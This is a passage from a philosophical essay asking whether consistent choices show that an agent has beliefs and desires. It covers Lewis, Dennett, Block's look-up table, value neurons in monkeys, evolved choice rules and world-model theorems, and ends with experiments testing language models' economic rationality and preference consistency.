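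In later work, Lewis combined the requirements about evidence and action. On Elliott's reconstruction, a state counts as a particular system of beliefs and desires only if any new evidence the agent might receive would change it into a suitably revised system, which would then produce actions that made sense given the revised beliefs and desires. In Elliott's example, Karl fears clowns, but the circus never comes to town. He may never run away from a clown, but part of what it is for him to have this fear is that he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. Even a long and perfectly consistent record of choices leaves out most facts about how an agent would respond to other evidence.

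Lewis also restricted what an agent can want for its own sake. In a passage Elliott quotes, Lewis wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He placed similar limits on which hypotheses an agent can find plausible before it has any evidence. These limits help us choose between interpretations that explain the same behaviour, but they are harder to apply to a worm. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. If so, we have fewer grounds for ruling out interpretations of an unfamiliar agent.

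Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) add that we should interpret an agent as a member of its kind. He compares Karl, his example agent, to a mass-produced calculator. In normal calculators of this type, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. In a defective one, that state may not have its normal effects, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl might want fame even though nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that normally plays the role of wanting fame in human beings.

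One agent's test score therefore matters less than how agents of its kind normally work. A patient who violates GARP after brain damage may still have the same desires as other people. If an agent is the only one of its kind, Lewis accepts that we have to interpret it individually.

The balance does badly by these standards because it returns to the same state whenever the pans are cleared, so nothing it has weighed affects later weighings. The worm does better, since training changes its later choices. But Lewis would also require its states to work together as beliefs and desires do. One sign of this would be a stored trace of where food is that led the worm to approach that place when hungry but avoid it when something harmful was also there. The GARP experiment did not test for anything like this.

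### Dennett and the thermostat

Dennett explained how to use the intentional stance in *True Believers* (1981). We work out what something ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do what best serves its desires given those beliefs. For Dennett, being a believer is just being something whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously".

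A thermostat is the limiting case. We can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns on the boiler when it believes the room is colder. Dennett was willing to say that it has a few very minimal beliefs. Little about the device makes them beliefs about a room, since it could just as well control the temperature of a fish tank. If we gave it several ways to detect cold, a way to tell whether anyone was at home, and the means to order more fuel, it would work properly in fewer kinds of surroundings, and it would become clearer what its states were about. Dennett thought that no single step in this process would suddenly give the device real beliefs.

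But he didn't count everything as a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there, but we could already predict this without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Likewise, "the heavier side goes down" predicts everything the pan balance does, and we predict nothing more by adding that the balance wants this.

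Even if physics could in principle predict everything people do too, an intentional description would capture what physically different actions have in common. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's body without thinking of him as someone who wanted to buy shares. Their predictions would be perfect, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, with quite different movements.

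Dennett's criterion is harder to apply to the machine that spends half its money on each fruit. We can predict its purchases perfectly either by supposing that it wants to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges, or by using its simple spending rule. To find out whether the first description has any advantage, we need a situation that doesn't involve spending money. Suppose the machine has 6 apples and 1 orange, and someone offers it 4 oranges for 2 of the apples. The swap would raise the product from 6 to 20, so an agent that wanted a high product would accept, but the machine would do nothing because it only has a rule for spending money.

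The GARP test can't reveal this difference, because it only examines choices made within budgets. Someone who wants oranges may buy them, swap for them, pick them from a tree or ask a friend for some. If one set of beliefs and desires predicted an agent's behaviour in all these situations, the agent would have a much better claim to a mind than one that only had a perfect GARP score. The worm's food choices don't meet this standard, because the account based on head bends can predict them without the utility function and can also predict how activating a particular neuron will affect the worm's movements.

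### How much rationality is enough

People violate the axioms all the time and still have beliefs. If having beliefs required perfect consistency, no one would have very many. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that perfect consistency is beyond any agent of limited size. If someone with 138 logically independent beliefs tried to check whether they could all be true by writing out every combination of true and false, there would be 2<sup>138</sup> combinations, or more than 10<sup>41</sup>. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton could not have finished even if it had started at the beginning of the universe. Some sets of beliefs can be checked faster, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them.

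The philosopher Stephen Stich used a more ordinary example against Dennett. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We understand this as a mistake, but it is hard to say which beliefs would make his action rational. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, but he may also know that 11 plus 12 is 23. Dennett replied that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes about the change. At that point the intentional stance stops working, and we need to know how he does subtraction. Dennett's reply seems plausible for the mistake itself, but we still have to explain how someone who makes it can have beliefs about lemonade and money.

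Interpretationists answer that an agent need only be approximately rational. Elliott shows that Lewis held this view throughout his work, although critics often describe him as looking for the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible. It is common sense that people make mistakes, so an interpretation on which the boy subtracts badly is better than one that gives him an ingenious reason for every coin.

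Davidson worried more about people who seem to accept a contradiction. He proposed that someone can believe a claim and also believe its opposite, provided she never puts the two together. Each belief can then make sense as part of its own network of attitudes. A mind may contain several such networks that partly overlap, and attitudes in one may affect attitudes in another without being reasons for them.

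This leaves open how much rationality is enough. Cherniak answered that an agent need only perform *some* of the actions that make sense given its beliefs and desires, and remove *some* of its inconsistencies. An experimenter could test for the second ability by showing an agent a cycle in its choices and seeing whether it revises any of them. A pan balance that sticks would fail this test, but an engineer could easily program a machine to pass it by finding cycles in a list of comparisons and deleting one comparison from each. Passing would therefore not be strong evidence of a mind either.

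Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a more exact approach. A pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data, including any exceptions, in less space than a complete list. We can apply this to the questionnaire about nine holiday packages, ignoring ties. Each of the 36 answers is a choice between two options, so listing them all takes 36 binary digits. There are 362,880 possible rankings of nine packages, so specifying one takes about 18.5 digits. If all the answers but one match a ranking, we can record the ranking and the exception in about 24 digits. With five exceptions, we would need about 37 digits, which is more than listing the answers takes.

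A single answer can cause several violations of transitivity. If someone's answers follow a ranking except that she chooses the eighth-ranked package over the top-ranked one, six sets of three packages become cycles. The median respondent was intransitive on six sets, so some people with that score may have been only one answer away from a perfect ranking. Under Dennett's standard, an ordinary person can therefore count as having preferences despite her violations.

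However, how much disorder it allows depends on how much data we have. If the experimenter asked each question twenty times, the full list would take 720 digits. A ranking that predicted only two-thirds of the answers would still reduce this to about 680. With enough repetition, even a slight tendency counts as a real pattern. A vending machine that follows a fixed ranking produces a perfect pattern, which saves even more digits.

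Stich argued that how much irrationality we allow in an agent depends on how closely it resembles us. The lemonade seller's mistake is easy to understand because we make similar mistakes. We might be unable to interpret an agent whose errors were as frequent as ours but quite unlike them. If Stich is right, our failure to interpret an unfamiliar agent may be better evidence that it differs from us than that it lacks beliefs.

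Approximate rationality explains how people can have minds despite violating the axioms, but it doesn't strengthen the case that a worm that satisfies them has a mind. If a rough fit is good enough, a perfect fit matters less than how many kinds of behaviour the pattern covers and whether it changes sensibly when the agent receives new evidence.

### The trilemma about representation theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson challenge the idea that an interpreter can use decision theory to work out the beliefs and desires of an agent, Karla, from physical facts. Their opponent thinks there are real facts about what Karla believes and that the physical facts determine them. On this view, if the interpreter can discover Karla's preferences from her behaviour, a representation theorem should then let them derive her credences and utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation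 theorem fails in at least one of three ways.

Under some theorems, Karla's preferences don't determine her beliefs. Suppose she considers two possibilities: that it snows in London and she has a successful career, and that it snows in Copenhagen and she has a successful career. She may well think one is more likely than the other. But if her preferences satisfy only the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, they can fit both a set of credences that makes the London possibility more likely and a set that makes the Copenhagen possibility more likely, for the reason we saw with the gardener.

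This uncertainty would also affect Davidson's attempt to interpret Karla's language. Suppose one description gives her a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and a second description reverses the numbers. If she accepts a sentence when her credence in it is above one half, she accepts the first sentence on one description and the second sentence on the other. Davidson's interpreter is supposed to assign meanings on which most of the sentences she accepts are true, but doesn't know which sentences she accepts.

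Other theorems give a unique answer but require too much. Savage's requires Karla to have preferences about acts that produce the same consequence in every state. A recent version needs only two such acts, but it still implies that if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, there must be an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act seems possible, and Karla may have no opinion about it. If having beliefs required preferences of this kind, nobody would have beliefs.

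The remaining theorems give a unique answer by using information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts. The philosopher James Joyce adds facts about which things Karla considers more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer." We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see how her choice could reveal which conditional she prefers.

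Elliott replies that Lewis never planned to derive all of someone's beliefs from her preferences. A theorem's axioms also often require more than the theory behind it does. Jeffrey's theorem, for example, assumes uncountably many propositions, but his theory can apply to someone who considers only a few. Lewis only needed Karl's attitudes to fit together well enough, and he could use evidence and limits on reasonable belief to choose between interpretations that explained the same choices.

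Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate the appeal to evidence. To know how Karla ought to respond to her evidence, an interpreter must know what it seems to her to show and what she believed before, and those are mental facts too. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work out all these facts together. A state that round objects normally cause in people may be the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and actions we would expect from someone who had seen something round. The interpretations of experiences and beliefs therefore constrain each other.

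This reply seems to defend Lewis successfully against the trilemma, because he didn't rely on the theorems in the way the trilemma assumes. But it doesn't prove that his fuller set of principles would single out one interpretation. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two different interpretations could fit all the known principles perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. That remark expresses his confidence that there is an answer, but gives no argument for it.

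The trilemma is less of a problem for interpretationists who accept that some questions about beliefs have no answer. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, but the comparison is unconvincing if the interpretations disagree about whether Karla expects snow in London. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could fit the same behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. But all three philosophers needed more than consistent preferences to interpret an agent at all.

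For Lewis and Davidson, whether an agent has a mind depends partly on what causes its choices, so a good interpretation of its behaviour is not enough. Elliott quotes Lewis as calling himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires", meaning that they are inner states that cause what we do. Davidson held that a reason must cause an action to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* contrasts this position with an earlier view on which reasons explain actions only by fitting them into a rational pattern. A machine that produced rational behaviour by looking up each response in an enormous table could fit the pattern without having any inner states that worked as beliefs and desires do.

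## Finding out what produces the choices

Suppose two agents would make the same choice from every menu, but only one of them has beliefs and desires. If this is possible, even a complete record of an agent's choices can't show that it has a mind, and anyone judging whether it has one must find out what produces the choices. The best-known argument that this is possible uses an imaginary machine that holds conversations.

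### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, then keep only those that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. The list is enormous but finite. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

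When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that string. When the person replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything a person might type in an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine presumably has no beliefs or desires either.

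Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, but his argument rules out only some ways of producing it. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms.

The same method could in principle control a whole body. Block argues that an intelligent creature's senses could pass on a finite number of signals, like a camera that records a grid of black and white dots. Programmers could then list a response to every possible history of signals. In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a Martian computer controls a brainless human body using a finite list of what a typical human would do given each past history and present stimulation. The body would buy fruit as consistently as a typical person, but Peacocke holds that it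 has no beliefs or desires because it is only a puppet.

Block argues that such a machine would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, even if nobody could build it. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But the claim is about what intelligence *is*, so if it is true, it must be impossible for anything to have that capacity without intelligence, including a machine that could never exist.

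This answer works against someone who defines minds by behaviour. It has less force against a judge who treats behaviour only as evidence, because the judge can ignore physically impossible explanations. If no look-up table could physically sustain an hour's conversation, a good conversation of that length is strong evidence that something other than a table produced it.

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block points out that this already makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine, which is what he was arguing.

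Another reply is that the machine's answers show the programmers' intelligence rather than its own. Block agrees, because if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he says a machine that people design could have intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems.

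The machine lacks intelligence because its information processing is so elementary, not because its answers came from someone else. Block says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come about by cosmic accident.

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man reciting romantic poetry that someone else whispers to him. But a listener who heard only the poetry could not tell that the words weren't the man's own, so the reply still seems to depend on how the words were produced, even if not on what is inside the speaker.

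An interpretationist can instead accept that Block's machine and Peacocke's body have minds. This view is consistent, but it implies that a set of tapes and a rule for searching them could believe most of what Aunt Bertha believes.

### A table for a hundred drinks

A look-up table that passes a test of choices is easy to build. A hundred drinks form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). The table needs one bit per pair to record which drink to choose, so it takes up about 620 bytes. If its entries follow a ranking of the drinks, its choices will be transitive.

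A second device stores a number for each of the 100 drinks and, when offered two drinks, chooses the one with the higher number. If both devices follow the same ranking, they make the same choice from each of the 4,950 pairs.

The two devices respond differently when we change them. To add another drink, we must write 100 new entries in the table, but only one new number in the second device. If we raise the number of the fiftieth-ranked drink above all the others, the second device chooses that drink from every pair, and its choices remain transitive. If we reverse the table's entry for the first- and fiftieth-ranked drinks, only that choice changes, which creates 48 three-drink cycles, one for each drink ranked between them.

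If menus can list two or more drinks, a table covering every menu would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries, but the second device could still choose from any menu by finding the highest number. A judge who can offer unexpected menus can therefore rule out a complete table in practice.

But ruling out the table doesn't show that the agent has a mind. A vending machine could store a number for each of 100 drinks and dispense the available drink with the highest number. The numbers would produce its choices, but they wouldn't give it any information about the world or make it want a drink.

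### Models that mirror the process

The economist Peter Wakker's terms *homeomorphic* and *paramorphic* describe the difference between the two devices. Ross (2020) explains them in *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, a review of Bourgeois-Gironde's book. A model is homeomorphic if its structure maps onto the cognitive processes that produced the data, and paramorphic if it doesn't. If we stretch "cognitive" to cover machines, a utility function is a homeomorphic model of the device with 100 numbers and a paramorphic model of the table. The function fits both sets of choices perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit which kind of model it is.

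According to Ross, Gul and Pesendorfer treat the relationship between the axioms and psychological processes as merely paramorphic. Bourgeois-Gironde rejects that view but doesn't assume in advance how closely the two will match. This seems sensible, since the match may differ between agents, and even between two kinds of choice by the same agent. Finding out how close it is requires examining what happens inside the agent. If something there varies with the model's utilities, and changing it shifts the agent's choices as the model predicts, the model probably does more than summarize those choices.

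### Neurons that respond to value

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such a signal in monkeys. They offered each monkey different amounts of two juices and recorded the activity of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, we can measure both on one scale by counting a drop of grape as worth three drops of apple.

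The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices offered. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and would respond about equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. A third group responded to the type of juice chosen, regardless of the amount. These responses did not depend on which side the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it, so the neurons were not simply controlling the movement. In 2008 the same researchers reported that neurons responding to the value of one juice were not affected by which other juice was offered. A utility model requires values that stay the same across menus, and such values help to keep choices transitive.

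These results were only correlations, so the neurons might have had no effect on the choices. Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by passing electric currents through the region. Weak currents could raise the value a monkey placed on an individual offer, which shifted its choices in a predictable direction. This resembles raising one of the numbers in the second device. Stronger currents made the monkey's choices more variable.

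Work on rats fits this account less well. Gardner, Schoenbaum and colleagues reported in 2017 that switching off the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect rats' choices between foods, although it did affect their performance on a task that required adjusting to a change in a food's value. In 2021, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned whether the brain normally represents value on a single scale. They argued that animals may instead learn directly what to do in each situation, and that neurons' activity can vary with value without representing it.

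The stimulation results are good evidence that something like a utility helps cause monkeys' choices between juices. They don't show that utilities produce most of the monkeys' other choices. If finding such a signal were enough to show that an agent had desires, the vending machine with 100 numbers would have them too.

### States that track the world and states that set goals

Functionalists require more than a stored value. In *Rational Causes*, a doctoral thesis on preferences in social science, Till Grüne identifies beliefs and desires by the causal roles they play together in producing behaviour.

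Grüne also shows why a belief and a desire can make sense of an action without explaining it. Hans usually visits his grandmother because he wants to inherit her money, but he once went purely out of fondness for her. Both motives fit today's visit equally well, so to explain it we have to know whether greed, fondness or both caused him to go. Block makes a similar point about what counts as an action. The same series of movements can be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

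On a simple functionalist account, an agent needs some states that track the world and others that set its goals, and must be able to combine them in new situations. For example, a robot might fetch drinks from ten cupboards, each containing a different drink. The drinks can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so a look-up table covering ten possible requests for each arrangement would need more than 36 million entries. A robot that keeps one record for each cupboard's contents and one for the drink to fetch needs only eleven records.

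If this robot detects someone moving the tea, it updates its record of what is in the cupboards and can then fetch tea from a place where it has never found it before. If its goal changes to coffee, it uses the same record to find the coffee. Its records and goals can combine in many ways, which is characteristic of beliefs and desires.

In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested for a similar combination in rats. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some of them the pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than the other rats. The rats that pressed less had never become ill after pressing the lever, so they seem to have combined what they had learned about it with their new dislike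 of the pellets.

In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever even after the pellets had made them ill, seemingly out of habit. Before the illness, these rats and those with less training all pressed a lever and received sugar, so a record of their choices alone might not have revealed the difference between them. The experimenters found the difference by changing the value of the pellets and observing whether the rats' pressing changed too.

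Functionalists disagree about whether this much structure would give the robot beliefs about cupboards. The judge can't avoid this disagreement by running more consistency tests, because adding such structure doesn't necessarily make an agent more consistent.

### What the states are for

Some philosophers think a state needs more than the right causal role to count as a belief. It must also be able to be false, which would be impossible if it represented whatever caused it. *Teleological* theories explain error by attributing to the state a function that it can fail to perform, as a heart can fail to perform its function of pumping blood.

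Fred Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets align with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria downwards, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets guide them upwards, and the oxygen can kill them. But it isn't obvious that the magnets have misrepresented anything. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they are still doing it correctly.

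Ruth Millikan answers by looking at how the organism uses the state. The magnets' direction helps the bacterium only if it leads to water with little oxygen, so for Millikan it represents where that water is, and in the southern hemisphere it represents this wrongly. Dretske set a higher standard for beliefs in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A state must have come to control the agent's movements because of what it indicates, through learning during the agent's own life. The bacteria's magnets would not meet this standard, because evolution fixed how they guide the bacteria, but the rats' learning about the lever might.

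A pan balance has a function too, which is to show which of two weights is heavier, so a sticky balance can be wrong. But this function comes from the people who make and use balances, and a wrong result makes nothing better or worse for the balance itself.

The main objection to teleological theories is that they make minds depend on the past. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk and choose as Davidson did, but on these theories its states would have no functions, so it would have no beliefs. Millikan accepts this result, but many philosophers think it counts against the theory, and a functionalist could say that the copy has beliefs from the start. If Millikan is right, even a perfect scan of what is happening inside an agent would not show whether it has a mind unless we also knew the agent's history.

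### Consistency from natural selection

Natural selection can give states a function, but it can also produce consistent choices in an organism that has no beliefs or desires. Suppose female beetles lay eggs on three kinds of plant. Eight offspring survive on plant A, five on B and two on C. Each female finds two of the three kinds, with every pair equally likely, and chooses between them by an inherited rule. A rule picks one plant from each of the three pairs, so there are eight possible rules, and two of them are cyclic.

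A beetle that always chooses the better plant averages (8 + 8 + 5) / 3, or 7, surviving offspring. One with a cyclic rule chooses each plant once across the three pairs, so it averages (8 + 5 + 2) / 3, or 5. If the rules start equally common and growth continues at these rates for 20 generations, there will be more than 800 beetles with the best rule for every one with a given cyclic rule. Nearly all the beetles will then choose as if maximising surviving offspring.

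No beetle needs to estimate how many offspring will survive, or even to compare the three plants on a single scale. Three reflexes, one for each pair of plants, are enough. The beetles resemble the look-up table, except that nobody filled in the entries. Natural selection produced the reflexes and has no intelligence, so we can't attribute the beetles' good choices to the intelligence of a maker.

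In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can reasonably treat an organism as an agent with a goal when its traits have evolved to contribute to one overall aim. Doing so can help them understand what the traits are for. But an organism can behave as though it were pursuing reproductive success without deliberating about it. The beetles' rules spread because they led to more surviving offspring, which the beetles need not want.

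Evolved choices may not maximise the average number of offspring. Suppose one inherited rule always yields three offspring a year, while another yields one in bad years and six in good years. If the years alternate, the second rule averages 3.5 a year, but over two years the number of animals following it multiplies by 6, compared with 9 for the first. Selection will favour the safer rule. An observer who saw only these choices might conclude that the animals avoid risk because they dislike it, when they avoid it because selection removed those that took it.

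Three reflexes are enough to deal with three plants, but an organism that pursued many goals in a complicated environment would need far more. This is the starting point for the best defence of behavioural evidence, which is that some kinds of success are very hard to explain unless the agent contains information about its world.

### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, we can work out a world model from what it does. This model approximates the probability that each action, in each state, will lead to each possible next state.

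The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. There must be at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent must accept goals from us, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence, and a goal may also include alternatives.

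The theorem requires the agent to be competent at goals up to some depth *n*, meaning that its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its maximum failure rate. It doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy any axioms.

To see how the proof works, suppose a lever sometimes produces tea. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then get tea *at most* *r* times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and then get tea *more than* *r* times in ten pulls. The button it presses first shows which outcome it is relying on.

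Suppose the lever produces tea 70% of the time. If *r* is 6, the probability of getting tea at most six times is about 35%, so the best choice is blue. If *r* is 7, the probability of getting tea at most seven times is about 62%, so the best choice is red. An agent that always makes the best choice will therefore switch from blue to red when *r* reaches 7, which tells us that the probability of tea is about 7/10. We can repeat this for every action and state. If *P* is the true probability, the error in our estimate is at most

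√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for a depth of 101, and about 0.007 for a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. But the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

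*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided *δ* is less than one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Under the second result, an agent that observed nothing useful could still choose the right button and then act at random until it achieved the goal, without ever detecting that it had done so. Cifuentes notes that if we instead define goals by what the agent observes, it may be able to perform perfectly without a model of the underlying world.

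Passing a consistency test isn't enough to meet the theorem's conditions. An agent can choose consistently without being good at achieving anything, and the test covers only one set of preferences, not a wide range of goals. Consistency tests also usually involve choices with immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such one-step goals without containing a world model. If the red button produces tea more often than the blue one, an agent seeking tea only has to press red. It would press red whether the probabilities were 60% and 50% or 6% and 5%.

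Satisfying Savage's axioms doesn't help either, because the credences his theorem assigns may have nothing to do with how the world works, as in the example of the balance with eight hooks. The world-model theorem is more informative because it assumes that the agent reliably succeeds at many goals, which it can't do unless its behaviour reflects the real probabilities.

Having such a model may not amount to having beliefs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy for acting can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment. A railway timetable contains information about trains but has no beliefs about them. The theorem also applies to look-up tables. If Block's programmers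 wrote down a good enough response to every goal, we could recover a world model from their table, so the theorem doesn't refute Block.

Success across many goals makes look-up tables a less plausible explanation in practice. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10<sup>600</sup> goals that combine two alternatives of depth ten, and no physical table could hold a response to each of them. The proof uses only a few goals, so a designer who knew them in advance could prepare the answers. But if we choose the goals unpredictably after the agent is finished, and it keeps succeeding, it must be working out its responses from something much smaller than a table of every answer.

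We can then test whether the agent uses the same information for different goals, as a functionalist would require. Suppose the lever breaks and the agent finds this out while fetching tea. If it has a single record of how the lever works, it should also stop relying on the lever the next time it needs hot water to wash a cup. If it keeps pulling the lever until it fails at that task too, it probably has separate habits for tea and for washing up.

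## Judging a language model

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually train it further to give replies that people rate highly, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. To test a model's preferences, an experimenter describes options in a prompt, the text the model responds to, and counts its reply as a choice. The options can be any outcomes that words can describe, whereas worms can choose only between things that fit in a laboratory dish.

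### A hundred points to spend

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the GARP test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: meat and tomatoes; two risky assets; money today and money in a month; and money for the decision maker and money for a stranger. Each version had 100 runs of 25 decisions.

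Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP, depending on the version, and the average score on Afriat's index was at least 0.997. People who faced the same decisions averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Of random choosers, 99.9% would have failed GARP, so GPT was not choosing at random.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the choices in each version. The function's weight measures how much one good counts compared with the other, with 0.5 meaning that they count equally. Its curvature determines how strongly the chooser responds to prices. People's weights and curvatures depended on what they were choosing. For example, they gave their own payment a weight of 0.735 against the stranger's, but today's money a weight of 0.513 against next month's. GPT's weights all fell between 0.501 and 0.512, and its curvatures between 0.466 and 0.520.

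A simple rule would produce a weight and a curvature of exactly 0.5. The prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units", and the rule is to divide the points in proportion to the two values of X. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, a machine following this rule spends 75 of its 100 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes, and gets 225 units of meat and 25 of tomatoes. Its purchases always maximise the square root of the quantity of meat plus the square root of the quantity of tomatoes, so it would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets. The estimates are so similar across the four versions that GPT was probably responding to the exchange rates and hardly at all to what it was buying, though they don't prove that it followed this rule.

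The results also depended on how the prompt expressed the prices. When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same, but GPT's average score fell to about 0.9 in three versions and to 0.698 in the version with the stranger. When they listed eleven bundles from each budget line and asked for the best one, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. Rewording lowered some of the human scores too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar task GPT may rely on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

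*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer tests may be harder to pass. It also reports that Wen (2025) found a model satisfies GARP much less often when told to act as, say, an economist or a biotechnology expert. Chen and colleagues had found no such effect when they told GPT to act as an elderly person or a young child.

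### Ranking states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of options. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. They asked about only a selection of the 124,750 possible pairs.

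They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

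Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a random chooser. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

Other results bear more directly on beliefs and desires than the lack of cycles does. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates. In another test, larger models valued a starting situation more when it was more likely to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. A vending machine with a fixed ranking of 500 outcomes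 would not behave like this, so larger models' choices seem to depend on some information about what leads to what.

Newer models also pass. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. So the order is in the answers themselves and isn't a product of fitting a flexible function to them.

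### One noisy ranking or several

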